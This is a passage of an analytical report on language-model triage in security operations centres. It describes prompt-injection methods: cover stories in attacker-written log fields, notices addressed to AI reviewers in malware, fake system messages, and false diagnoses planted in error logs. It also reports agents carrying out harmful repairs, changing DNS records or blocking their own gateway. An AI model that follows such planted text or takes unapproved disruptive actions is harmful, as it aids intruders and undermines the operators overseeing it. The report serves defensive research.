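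Canale's results on direct commands are similar. Canale compared each simulated attack with a copy that differed only in having instruction-like strings in fields the attacker could write to. When the strings appeared in half of all such fields, 13 of the attacks shown to flash-lite and 7 of those shown to Gemini 4 contained them, and neither model closed any of these because of the text. When the strings filled every writable field of the attacks' own events, flash-lite closed one attack because of them but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and changed its verdict on some to "malicious". About one verdict in ten changed between runs anyway, so flash-lite's four changes may be noise.

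Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained hostile text. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and 88.2% at most. But these figures combine attacks with four aims: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking control of the output. A false alarm caused by planted text counts as a success just as a missed intrusion does, so the rates don't measure the share of real attacks that a model would close.

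One of their techniques, a particular problem for SOCs, splits the text across several log entries. A filter that examines one entry at a time finds nothing suspicious, but a model that reads the entries together sees the whole message. This worked 76.4% of the time. When input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks were combined, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded, similar to the share Pandey and Bhujang found with simpler defences.

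The choice of model probably explains some of the disagreement between these studies. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted instructions in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models assigned to diagnose and repair faults. When the models had permission to apply fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out none of the planted commands, while Llama 3.3 70B carried out 86.2%. Running a planted command is a different failure from calling an attack harmless, so these figures are weak evidence about triage. But a range that wide makes it unwise to apply one model's success rate to another.

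### Cover stories and an attacker who tries again

Fixed strings are a weak test, because an attacker who fails can try something else. Canale therefore had a second language model play the attacker. It wrote text for fields that an intruder would control in a real attack, such as the path of a program, a command line, a user agent or the written reason for using emergency access. After each attempt it received only the verdict and could then try again. The test used attacks from three simulated worlds that had at least one such field.

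| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |

Flash-lite closed 34 of its 46 attacks, 19 of them without any manipulation. Gemini 4 closed 8 of 28. A spending limit restricted Gemini 4 to fewer attacks and at most four attempts on each, so nobody knows whether its rate would have stayed at 17% after eight attempts.

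On the first attempt, the two models performed similarly. Gemini 4's 17% is four attacks out of 24, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 36%, and flash-lite's 22% is well within that range. Flash-lite did much worse than Gemini 4 only once the attacker could learn from failures.

A real SOC doesn't show intruders its verdicts, although an intruder may guess them from whether a stolen account keeps working. For an attacker with no feedback, the first-attempt rates are the better estimate. But an attacker who suspects which model a SOC uses could test text on that model beforehand and send only what worked. Canale did not test this directly, but strings written against the two Google models had some effect on a third model that Canale had trained. That model closed 11 of 34 attacks instead of 5 when the attacker could pick the best string for each.

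An attacker who tries repeatedly in the real network risks detection. More than 80% of the attempts led either model to call the activity malicious. A SOC that treats those verdicts as findings would therefore receive several warnings about an attacker who needs eight attempts, as long as a later "benign" verdict doesn't erase the earlier ones.

The successful strings were cover stories that presented the activity as approved by another team, described it as a routine check or cited a ticket number. Canale's prompt already included a rule to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. A model can follow that rule perfectly and still believe a cover story, because the rule only covers what the model should obey.

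An attacker can include a maintenance ticket number in a command line. The model is right to treat the number as data, but it still has to interpret it, and in most companies a ticket number suggests ordinary work because honest engineers write them too. Telling the model to ignore everything an outsider might have written would hide the attack along with the attacker's cover story.

A stricter instruction could tell the model to accept a claim only if another source confirms it. The attacker must not be able to write to that source, which could be the ticket register. The background that Canale supplied covered people, services and devices but not tickets, so the model could judge only whether the ticket number looked plausible. Access to the register might have exposed some of the stories. It would not help against an intruder who copies a genuine ticket number from an earlier log, unless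 the system also checks that the ticket covers this machine, person and time.

False claims of authority can be part order and part cover story. Those that Pandey and Bhujang tested asserted a fact about the entry and also told the model how to label it. This may explain why marking the fields as untrusted sharply reduced their success but didn't eliminate it. An attacker can drop the order and keep only the claim, which leaves much less for the marking to block.

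### Text for AI reviewers in real malware

Attackers have begun to try this outside laboratories. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample that contained a direct command to any AI model analysing it. The command failed in the researchers' tests. The sample looked like a prototype or an isolated component, and they could only guess why it was made. Check Point's *AI Evasion*, a shorter account for a general audience, calls the sample the first documented case of malware that uses prompt injection to get itself classified as benign.

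In March 2026 the network company Cloudflare found something similar on its own platform, where customers can run small programs called Workers. One script that sent traffic through a proxy contained thousands of lines of repeated notices in several languages, addressed to AI reviewers and vouching for the code. *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's researchers then tested the method by adding between one and more than a thousand such notices to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive. Seven models judged the scripts in 18,400 calls. The paper doesn't name the models, but divides them into cheaper models and the developers' flagships.

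Adding a few notices made the scripts harder to detect. With 20 or fewer, the most vulnerable of the cheaper models recognised 67% of the scripts as malicious, down from 90%. Adding thousands, as in the original script, tended to make detection more likely, because models took the repetition as a warning sign. Across all seven models, detection was 67% for the unaltered scripts, 53% when notices made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter.

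The last comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the notices. Twenty notices are a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and the models did badly on large files with or without them. They recognised nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes. In at least one size group, adding 20 notices raised detection by almost five percentage points. An attacker may therefore gain more by hiding a few harmful lines in a large, legitimate software library than by adding notices addressed to the model.

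A small number of notices had little effect on one flagship model, but it recognised only 67% of the scripts even without them. The cheaper model that fell to 67% had started at 90%. Resisting manipulation and finding attacks are separate abilities, so a SOC that tests only the first may choose a model that misses attacks even when nobody tries to manipulate it. Every script in the study was malicious, so the results don't measure how often the models would have flagged harmless code as malicious.

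Newer malware contains more elaborate messages aimed at AI analysts. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, analyses a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers. The group attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about errors such as full disks and expired sessions, formatted like an AI analysis tool's internal messages. They are meant to make the tool stop or refuse its analysis rather than judge the program benign. SentinelLABS did not measure whether the messages work.

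Reports like these show that attackers now write text for AI systems to read, but not how often it works. Researchers can publish only the samples they notice, and they are less likely to see one that an automated analyst wrongly dismissed.

### Newer models

Gemini 4 is the newest model that these studies name in a test of triage verdicts. In Canale's experiments, it missed fewer attacks than the smaller flash-lite and did not follow crude commands, and persistent attackers succeeded against it less often. Cloudflare likewise found most flagship models hard to fool with hidden notices. As SOCs replace older models, crude prompt injection will probably matter less, and the published attack success rates for models like gpt-4o-mini will probably look too high.

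There is much less evidence of better judgement on ordinary alerts. Gemini 4 still missed 12 of 39 attacks that had not been disguised to fool it, five fewer than a far cheaper model. It ran at a low reasoning setting, and a higher one might do better, though the extra review in two of the GPT-4.1 designs made the verdicts worse. A model's size also does not predict how well it will triage. Tsegai and colleagues found that, with the design that requires evidence before dismissal, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) equalled GPT-4.1, while open models with 70 and 120 billion did much worse.

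None of these studies measured how often a model closed real attacks in a working SOC. They also didn't give the same alerts to human analysts, so a model that closes 31% of real attacks could be better or worse than the analysts who would otherwise review the alerts.

No one gave an adaptive attacker more than four attempts against Gemini 4, or tested how well a carefully rehearsed cover story works on its first use in a real network. The design with the lowest error rate, 3.1%, has not been tested on manipulated logs. It can dismiss an alert based on positive evidence that the activity was harmless, and an attacker's cover story is meant to supply such evidence.

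## What does the restriction guarantee, and what can an attacker still do?

The protection from escalate-only authority comes from the system around the model. A cover story can be just as convincing as it would be without the restriction, and attackers can still benefit in other ways from the text they write.

### The guarantee as an argument

The guarantee follows from four statements about the system:

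1. The detection rule compares events with fixed conditions and does not interpret their text as instructions or explanations.
2. The final severity is never below the rule's severity.
3. The model has no way to change an alert's status, a detection rule or an exception.
4. Any code that closes alerts automatically ignores the model's output.

If all four are true, no text in the telemetry can make the model remove a fired alert. The text can change what the model writes, but no automatic step that lowers or closes an alert depends on that output.

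The argument does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation, so it holds even if the model is weak and the attacker knows the prompt and can try a thousand times. Defences meant to make the model itself resistant give much less assurance. In a post about its own product's controls, the security company e2e-assure cites joint research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that tested twelve published defences against prompt injection. The researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

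Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, uses the same kind of argument to address a different danger, a model that shuts down important systems. Fixed code blocks every disruptive action against the most critical machines, whatever the model proposes. His proof assumes that the list of critical machines is correct, that the tools do only what the code asks of them, and that an attacker can alter at most one log record per decision. The last assumption seems unnecessary, because altering more records wouldn't change the list or the code either. The correctness of the list matters much more, and Addington's code treats any machine missing from it as critical. In both designs, people can check the assumptions by inspecting code, lists and permissions, which is easier than predicting how a model will react to new text.

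### What breaks the premises

A SOC can violate the first premise without using a model. Suppose its analysts are tired of alerts about the company's scanner and write an exception for any request whose user agent starts with "AcmeScan". The exception is fixed code that gives the same result every time, but an attacker who copies that name is also exempt. An exception that checks the scanner's network address and the test calendar would be much harder to abuse.

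*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions into cloud accounts, recommends separating the fields that the cloud provider generates from those the client supplies, and never letting code that connects events read the client's fields in raw form. A signature can't follow this advice completely, because it has to search client-supplied text for strings such as `/etc/passwd`. Detection rules can follow a weaker version, in which client-supplied text may cause an alert but never prevent one.

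Rules that read log files also depend on the program that writes and parses those logs. If that program records outside input carelessly, an attacker can forge entries or cut them short, and the rule may then never receive the text it is meant to match. Software developers knew about this problem, called log injection, long before language models.

The second premise can fail after triage, for instance when another program recalculates severities overnight from a field the model filled in. A simple scheduled audit can catch this if the system stores the severity the rule originally assigned where nothing can overwrite it. The audit would list every alert that now ranks below its original severity and the account that changed it.

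Permissions are harder to audit because several AI agents may read the same logs. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports on a demonstration by the security company Tenet in August 2026. A website's firewall correctly blocked an attacker's request but logged it, including the attacker's text in the user agent. When a user later asked a coding assistant to review and fix the errors, the assistant treated that text as a finding and changed the site's address records, which allowed the attacker to redirect the site's web traffic and email. Tenet reported a 90% success rate against Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6.

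The firewall had worked as intended, and the damage came from a different tool that had write permission. Tenet also found that one agent could pass the attacker's advice to another as its own analysis. A SOC could have this problem if its triage model isn't allowed to close alerts but a second assistant, which is allowed to edit noisy rules, reads the triage model's notes. The third premise therefore has to cover every agent that reads telemetry or text derived from it.

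The guarantee assumes that the code that closes alerts does not depend on the model's output. This premise is the easiest to break by accident. A colleague unaware of the restriction might write a script that closes alerts when the model's notes contain "false positive". The script looks permissible because it is fixed code, but it lets the model decide which alerts are closed.

### When no rule has fired

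The guarantee covers only alerts that a rule has already raised. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily attackers can prevent an alert. The study examined 292 rules that detect suspicious programs starting on Windows computers, all from Sigma, a public collection that many SOCs use. For each rule, the researchers tried to reproduce the activity it was meant to catch, then looked for a command that did the same thing without triggering that rule or any additional one.

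Researchers completely evaded 110 rules and partly evaded another 19, which is 44% of the total. They made small changes to commands, such as adding extra quotation marks around an option, using its long form instead of its short one, or changing the order. Evasion looked possible for 51 more rules, but the researchers could not confirm it. Another 12 were faulty and did not detect what their authors intended. The study covers a single type of rule as it stood in February 2021, and many of the rules will have changed since. Still, the researchers expect similar gaps in other collections, because nobody can list every variation of a command in advance. Attackers can also test their commands against public rules before using them.

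When no rule fires, the rule severity is "none", so taking the maximum of the rule's and the model's severities gives no protection. In many SOCs the model receives only alerts, so the event never reaches it. If it does receive other events, a cover story helps the attacker as much as it would against a model that can close alerts, because a "benign" verdict leaves nothing in the queue. An attacker can also evade a high-severity rule and trigger only a low-severity one, which sets the alert's minimum severity too low.

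When an attack triggers no rule, the best remedy is more detection code, which doesn't have to rely on exact matching. Uetz and colleagues built a classifier that compares new events with both existing rules and known harmless activity. It runs beside the ordinary rules, and the system merges the two sets of alerts, so the classifier can add an alert but never remove one. They tested it on four weeks of events from a company network with more than 50,000 users. At its default setting, it found 70% of the 512 evasions they had written, with no false alerts.

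This classifier measures similarity and does not evaluate explanations, so a note about an approved test would not affect it the way it might affect a language model. An attacker might still make a command resemble harmless ones. A SOC could also apply the escalate-only restriction to the classifier's alerts, so that a language model could add to them but not remove them.

### When the analyst believes the summary

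Under escalate-only authority, an analyst still has to close most alerts and will often read the model's summary before deciding. An attacker who can't get the model to close an alert can therefore try to use the summary to get the analyst to close it. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, attacker text distorted summaries even more easily than verdicts.

This has also worked on commercial software. The security company LevelBlue manipulated a Microsoft product's summaries of Windows event logs, and Microsoft decided the problem did not meet its threshold for immediate repair. In a talk for the Black Hat security conference, Nakajima (2026) cites another case, in which a script contained comments instructing the model to omit obvious signs of an attack from its summary, even though the analyst would see the raw log beside it.

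An attacker can manipulate a summary without making it look strange. In *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster from Microsoft, Wilson built a triage agent and altered exactly one piece of evidence in each trial. Changing one attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent. An analyst looking for confused writing or odd logic would therefore find nothing wrong.

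The obvious defense is to show the rule's own evidence next to the summary. Fixed code can display the rule's name, its severity, the matched text and the raw event, and label every field that the client wrote. The analyst would then see `/etc/passwd` and a status of 200 even if the summary mentions only a routine test. e2e-assure goes further by requiring its model to cite the IDs of the events behind a conclusion. Fixed code then retrieves those events and checks that they support the conclusion.

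Such displays help against omissions and invented facts, but they help less when the facts are right and the explanation is wrong. The matching text proves only that the rule fired, which the analyst already knew. The display should therefore include records that could confirm or refute the explanation, such as the test calendar and the scanner's address. Fixed code can look these up too. e2e-assure similarly concedes that real evidence can narrowly support a wrong conclusion.

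The analyst also has to look at the evidence, and people often don't when a machine has already given them an answer. Researchers call this automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes two resulting errors, following wrong advice and overlooking a problem that the machine did not report. A summary that leaves out an attack can cause the second error even if everything in it is true.

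Practitioners expect this to happen in SOCs. In almost all of the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, participants rated over-reliance the highest of five risks. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One SOC manager said that after the model works well for a while, somebody skips a review because that is easier, and the habit spreads without anyone having decided to trust the model. Participants also mentioned time pressure and exhaustion, which are already present in a SOC with too many alerts.

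Better explanations can make people rely on the machine more, so they do not reliably prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the whole task. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

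A SOC could apply this by asking the analyst for a first opinion based on the rule's evidence before showing the summary. Or it could show the evidence the model collected but hide any "benign" verdict, which has no effect on the alert anyway. Both options lose some of the time the summary was meant to save. Most of the research behind them comes from outside security operations, so a SOC would need to test them, for instance by planting known attacks with misleading summaries and counting how many its analysts close.

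Summaries can also mislead when no attacker has altered the logs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model reduced effort and were easier to read.

### Four things an attacker may want

Attackers can write text for a SOC's model for reasons other than hiding an attack. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026, lists four effects such text can have. Escalate-only authority partly blocks one of these effects and does not block the other three.

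| Effect | What remains possible under escalate-only authority |
|---|---|
| Suppressed detections | The model cannot suppress an alert that a rule raised, but text can talk it out of a finding of its own |
| Decoy investigations | Text can make harmless activity look like an attack, and the model can give it a high severity |
| Denial of analysis | The alert stays open at the rule's severity, but the analyst gets no help with it |
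| Attacker-directed tool calls | Text can steer any tool that the model has permission to use |

Seymour, who works at Salesforce, catalogued the attacker-written fields that end up in a working SIEM, then tested whether text in each field reached and influenced the agents that use the SIEM. The published abstract gives no success rates, and AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026) says it publishes posters as submitted. The poster therefore supports the list of effects, but not a ranking of how likely they are.

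Denial of analysis does less damage here than in a system that treats a missing answer as harmless. It may even help the defenders, because if an attacker adds text that makes the model refuse, the refusals will cluster on the attacker's own requests. Fixed code can count refusals for each source and raise a finding when there are too many. The attacker could respond by also provoking refusals on harmless traffic, but this would be easier to notice.

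An assistant that cannot write to the SIEM can still do harm through its tool calls. e2e-assure describes EchoLeak, a demonstration in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking on anything. A triage model that can read sensitive logs and look up outside addresses could leak data in a similar way, even if it cannot close alerts. Fixed code should therefore also control which addresses the model can contact and what it can send.

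### Using the power to escalate

An attacker can more easily make the model raise an alarm than keep it from raising one. To trigger an alarm, the attacker can use harmless activity and choose text that resembles a known attack. A SOC also usually wants its model to escalate when the evidence is unclear, and most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed argued for this bias.

Attackers could flood a SOC before it had language models by repeatedly triggering noisy rules. But each rule fixed the severity of its alerts, so ten thousand failed requests produced ten thousand low-severity alerts, which analysts could leave at the bottom of the queue. If a model can raise severity, an attacker can write a request that causes the model to raise a low-severity alert to critical.

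The attacker can use such decoys to bury a real alert. For example, an intruder whose data theft will trigger a high-severity rule can send requests shortly beforehand that the model raises to critical. The real alert stays open at high, as guaranteed, but analysts handle the decoys first. If the theft takes an hour and the analysts need two hours to clear the alerts ahead of the real one, the theft will be over before they reach it.

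Forced false alarms can expose the attacker because analysts see them. Each one gives the analysts a source address and a sample of the text, and a sudden series suggests that someone is manipulating the model. Wilson thinks a SOC should monitor silent closures first, ahead of noisy escalations. This priority is sensible if an escalation only gives a person something to read, but it is unsafe if an escalation can trigger an automatic response.

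### Why an escalation must not trigger a disruptive response

Many SOCs respond to severe alerts automatically, for example by blocking an address, locking an account or disconnecting a computer from the network. An attacker who can raise an alert's severity may therefore be able to choose which of these actions the company takes against itself. One SOC manager in the study by Thurner and colleagues worried that a mistaken escalation could block a legitimate business partner or isolate a critical server.

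The clearest evidence that attacker-written telemetry can steer actions comes from the neighbouring field of IT operations, where language models diagnose faults and repair them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, attacked such agents from outside. Their attacker had no account with special rights and didn't know which model was in use. The attack had three steps:

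1. The attacker sends requests that cause errors, because applications tend to log errors together with the input that caused them. The input contains a plausible but false diagnosis and a repair that would weaken the system.
2. The errors become frequent enough to trigger an alert, which starts the agent. In the experiments, more than 100 web errors within a minute were sufficient.
3. The agent searches the logs for a cause, finds the false diagnosis and recommends the harmful repair or carries it out.

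The researchers tested three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. Another model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. By contrast, ten standard prompt injections all failed in the setting that had looked easiest to attack. The agents recognised more than half of them as malicious.

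The false diagnoses worked because they helped the agent with the task it already had. A triage model's task is to find attacks, so the equivalent injection would likely be text that describes a convincing attack. This is an inference, since Pasquini and colleagues did not test security triage, and the two models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old. GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better, and newer models may do better still.

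The agents also added true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. A person asked to approve the repair would see a false diagnosis supported by correct internal facts. Human approval is therefore a weaker protection than it sounds if the reviewer reads only the agent's report.

Their defence worked in every repeated trial. Before the agent reads the logs, fixed code substitutes a neutral label, such as "User#12", for every value that an outsider could have written. This works for IT operations because a fault can usually be diagnosed without those values. In triage, the same substitution would hide many attacks from the model. But a SOC could apply it to the part of the system that chooses an action. That part needs the identity of the affected machine and the rule that fired, but not the wording of the request.

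The condition for escalate-only triage follows from the maximum. Attacker-written text can raise the model's severity m, and with it the final severity. If an automatic response starts whenever the final severity reaches critical, such text can start it. The response therefore has to depend on the rule's severity r or on a person:

```
place in the queue:    max(r, m)
disruptive response:   r alone, or an analyst's approval
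```

A model's escalation can still start harmless steps, such as saving more logs or notifying the analyst on duty. An attacker may also trigger a severe rule on purpose. A SOC with automatic responses has that problem even without a model, and the condition only ensures that the model does not add to it.

Models also take wrong actions fairly often when allowed to act. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models 40 simulated break-ins each, with tools for isolating machines, blocking domains and resetting accounts. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted on innocent targets too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong action in 45% of the simulations and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%, with Gemini 3 and DeepSeek in between. The models checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions, depending on the model.

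The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to act. Newer versions of all four models also exist. In the same test, planted text that fit the situation also influenced the models' tool calls in 15% to 25% of the simulations, but obvious commands rarely worked.

Nguyen tested planted log text on a real security system whose model could change firewall rules. Without a defence, the text caused a harmful action in three of eight scenarios, and in one of them the system blocked its own network gateway. The full defence, which accepts a target only from a trusted field and not from the model's free text, reduced this to none of eight. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a third, and all eight scenarios used the same model and installation.

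A trusted field can also contain the wrong target. Huynh and colleagues point out that many users on a school network may share one address, so blocking it can disconnect all of them. Their system checks a list of protected addresses when an event arrives and again just before it changes the firewall, in case somebody has added the address in the meantime. Addington's system limits how many disruptive actions a model may take against a machine or account within a given time, and sends the decision to a person after more than three medium-risk actions in under a minute.

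Addington tested the basic checks on 50 synthetic incidents, with five runs each, but did not test the limits on sequences of actions. Harmful or incorrect actions fell from 22% to zero in cases with planted instructions or forged evidence against internal machines. The share of real threats handled correctly fell only from 98% to 94%.

If the rules rate an attack as low and only the model recognises it, waiting for a person to approve the response may make it too late. e2e-assure cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first machine, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. e2e-assure accepts the wait for approval for its most drastic actions and has the model prepare the case so that an expert can approve it quickly. It usually lets the system isolate a single workstation automatically. A SOC that follows the stricter condition would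 require approval there too, since an attacker might trick the model into isolating the workstation of the analyst on duty.

### Limits on escalation

Keeping automatic responses separate does not stop an attacker from flooding the queue. One remedy is to limit how many alerts from the same source the model may escalate per hour. Addington similarly treats the analyst's attention as scarce, but his numerical limits apply to actions rather than escalations.

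An attacker can get around a per-source limit by using many addresses, which are cheap to rent. This would be even easier if the source were identified by something the client supplies, such as a username or user agent, because the attacker could invent a new one for each request. A per-target limit would catch a flood from many addresses against one server, but the attacker could spread the decoys over other servers.

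The attacker can also exhaust a limit on purpose. An intruder who shares an office's network address with hundreds of employees could provoke enough false alarms to reach that address's limit before starting the real attack. The model would recognise the attack but could no longer raise the severity of its alerts. A single limit for the whole SOC would be worse, because one flood of false alarms could stop the model from escalating alerts from any address.

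How the system handles escalations beyond the limit therefore matters more than the size of the limit. It should never discard an escalation. It can leave each further alert at its rule's severity and attach it to one collective finding, which shows analysts that a source has reached its limit and lists the affected machines. An attacker who exhausts the limit then loses some secrecy, and no alert in the group falls below the severity its rule assigned.

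Requiring evidence for each escalation would stop the simplest decoys. Fixed code could reject an escalation that cites no event or rests only on text the client wrote. An attacker could still create decoys from real events, for example by failing to log in a few hundred times. These decoys take more effort and leave more traces, but they would pass the check because the cited events exist.

Putting findings that come only from the model in a separate queue protects rule-based alerts more reliably. Rule-based alerts stay in their own queue, sorted by the rule's severity, and the SOC reserves part of its analysts' time for each queue, so an attacker can't take time away from those alerts no matter how many model findings they provoke. An alert that the model has escalated can appear in both queues, with the rule's severity in one and the model's in the other, as long as an analyst must see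 both severities before closing either copy.

The attacker's best response is to flood the model's queue with decoys and then use a technique that no rule detects. The real attack would appear only as one finding among hundreds of decoys, in the queue that analysts have learned to trust least. A separate queue preserves the guarantee for alerts that rules raised, but makes the model less useful against attacks that the rules miss.

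## What does the restriction cost in alerts and analyst time?

A model with escalate-only authority can make each alert quicker to handle, but it cannot shorten the queue. It can't remove any of the rules' alerts, and it adds its own findings to them.

```
escalate-only:  alerts to read = rule alerts + model findings
closing model:  alerts to read = rule alerts + model findings − alerts it closes
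```

Most SOCs hope a language model will reduce the number of alerts their analysts have to read, and the reduction can be large. In Canale's simulation, the models closed about 90% of the false positives. Forbidding models to close alerts always adds analyst hours. Whether it also causes the team to miss attacks depends on analyst capacity, the number of alerts the team can read in a day.

### A day with 1,000 alerts

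Suppose a SOC's rules raise 1,000 alerts a day. Ten of them each concern a different attack, and the other 990 are harmless. An analyst takes 8 minutes to read an alert, and the team has a total of 40 hours a day for reading, so it can read 300 alerts a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the rules give every alert the same severity and that analysts correctly judge every alert they read.

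Suppose the SOC lets its model close alerts. The model closes 90% of the harmless ones but also mistakenly closes three of the ten real ones.

```
harmless alerts left:  990 − 891 = 99
attack alerts left:     10 −   3 = 7
queue:                  99 +   7 = 106
reading time:          106 × 8 minutes ≈ 14 hours
```

The analysts read all 106 alerts, find 7 attacks and have 26 hours left for other work.

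If the model may not close alerts, the analysts get through 300 of the 1,000. If they read the queue in random order, they find an average of 300/1,000 × 10 = 3 attacks. That is less than half of what they found when the model could close alerts, even though it wrongly closed three attacks.

Random order doesn't use the model's classifications, though. The model that closed 894 alerts classified the other 106 as suspicious, and under escalate-only authority it can escalate those 106 so that analysts read them first.

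```
raised alerts, all read:   106, with 7 attacks
capacity left:             300 − 106 = 194
alerts not raised:         1,000 − 106 = 894, with 3 attacks
attacks found among them:  3 × 194/894 ≈ 0.65
total:                     7 + 0.65 ≈ 7.7
```

With the same verdicts, analysts find slightly more attacks under escalate-only authority than when the model can close alerts. The gain comes from the time left after the first 106 alerts, which analysts spend on alerts that the closing model would have removed. The first seven attacks take about 2 hours of reading each, but the team then spends 26 hours to find another 0.65 of an attack, or about 40 hours per additional attack.

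Reading all 1,000 alerts would take 133 hours a day, the work of about 17 full-time analysts. A SOC with that many analysts finds all 10 attacks under escalate-only authority. If the model can close alerts, the SOC still finds 7, because the extra analysts can't read alerts that have left the queue.

### The same day with an attacker's text in the logs

Now suppose that all ten attacks carry a cover story that the model believes. The closing model closes all ten alerts, and the analysts find none of the attacks. Under escalate-only authority, the alerts stay open, but the model doesn't raise them.

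```
raised alerts, all read:   99, with no attacks
capacity left:             300 − 99 = 201
alerts not raised:         901, with 10 attacks
attacks found among them:  10 × 201/901 ≈ 2.2
```

Finding 2.2 attacks is better than finding none, but worse than the 3 that analysts would find by reviewing alerts in random order without a model. The model put 99 harmless alerts ahead of every real one. It never lowered an alert's severity, so the rule floor held, but raising some alerts still moved the others down the queue, which matters when analysts can't review them all.

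An attacker can also provoke false alarms. Suppose that the ten attacks are undisguised again, but text in harmless requests makes the model add 250 urgent findings. The top of the queue now holds 106 + 250 = 356 alerts, more than the 300 the team can read. If the analysts take them in random order, they find 7 × 300/356 ≈ 5.9 attacks on average, and they never reach the three attacks that the model failed to raise. The closing model does no better, because its queue also grows to 356.

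An attacker who can do one of these things can probably do both. If they do both, 349 harmless alerts (99 + 250) come before every real one, and the analysts find no real alerts under either design.

| Average attacks found, out of 10 | Closing model | Escalate-only, raised alerts first |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 7 | 7.7 |
| All ten attacks disguised | 0 | 2.2 |
| 250 forced false alarms | 5.9 | 5.9 |
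| Both | 0 | 0 |
| All ten disguised, capacity for the whole queue | 0 | 10 |

If the team reserves 100 of its 300 places for alerts that the model did not raise, it finds 10 × 100/901 ≈ 1.1 attacks instead of zero when the attacker does both. On a day without manipulation, the reserve doesn't reduce the number of attacks found, because the 106 raised alerts fit into the other 200 places. When the attacker only forces false alarms, the team finds 4.3 attacks instead of 5.9, because it spends a third of its time on alerts the model did not raise.

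All of this treats an unread alert as a missed attack, which is harsh but mostly fair, because an alert that nobody reads protects the company no better during an attack than a closed one. In the example, 700 alerts go unread each day, so the backlog reaches 21,000 after a month. Nobody will work through that many, and eventually someone will close the old ones without reading them. Until then, an open alert has the advantage of being recorded as unchecked, while a closed one is marked "benign", which may mislead anyone who later investigates the same machine.

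### What faster reading would change

An escalate-only model can raise analysts' capacity by collecting evidence and drafting notes, which shortens reading time. How much time this saves is not well known. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 250 security staff for the AI vendor Prophet Security, teams using AI had cut their investigation time by about a third on average. These are the respondents' own estimates, and Prophet Security sells the kind of product they were judging.

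If the estimate held in the example, an alert would take 5.3 minutes instead of 8, and the team could read 450 a day. If it read the raised alerts first, it would find 8.2 attacks instead of 7.7. Reading all 1,000 alerts would still take 89 hours. To finish in the 40 hours it has, the team would have to spend only 2.4 minutes on each alert, 70% less than the original 8.

The academic evidence is thinner. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on a small open-weight model on ten real alert tickets from a university SOC. The agent produced summaries and background within seconds. For eight tickets it found relevant information on the threat. For the other two it made up network addresses, file fingerprints or domain names, looked them up, and included the results in its report.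 The researchers did not time analysts with and without the agent, so nobody knows how much time it would save once analysts had checked its work. Ten tickets are also too few to establish an error rate, but if the true rate is near one in five, analysts would have to do that checking.

### How full real queues are

The example matters mainly if most SOCs cannot read every alert. Independent figures on alert volume mainly show how much SOCs differ. Albanese and colleagues give a range from a few dozen alerts a day in small organisations to tens of thousands in large ones. Yang and colleagues analysed alerts from a supercomputing centre at the upper end, which averaged at least 60,000 a day.

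For the share of alerts that nobody reads, the available numbers come mostly from companies with something to sell:

- Dropzone AI, which sells software that investigates alerts, found in its own survey that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated. Only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*.
- The Ponemon Institute surveyed organisations for Crogl, another AI vendor. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) gives the averages as 4,330 alerts a day, seven staff to handle them, and 37% investigated.
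- In Prophet Security's survey the average organisation left about 28% uninvestigated. The median organisation received only about 100 alerts a day, while a few very large ones pulled the mean close to 1,000.

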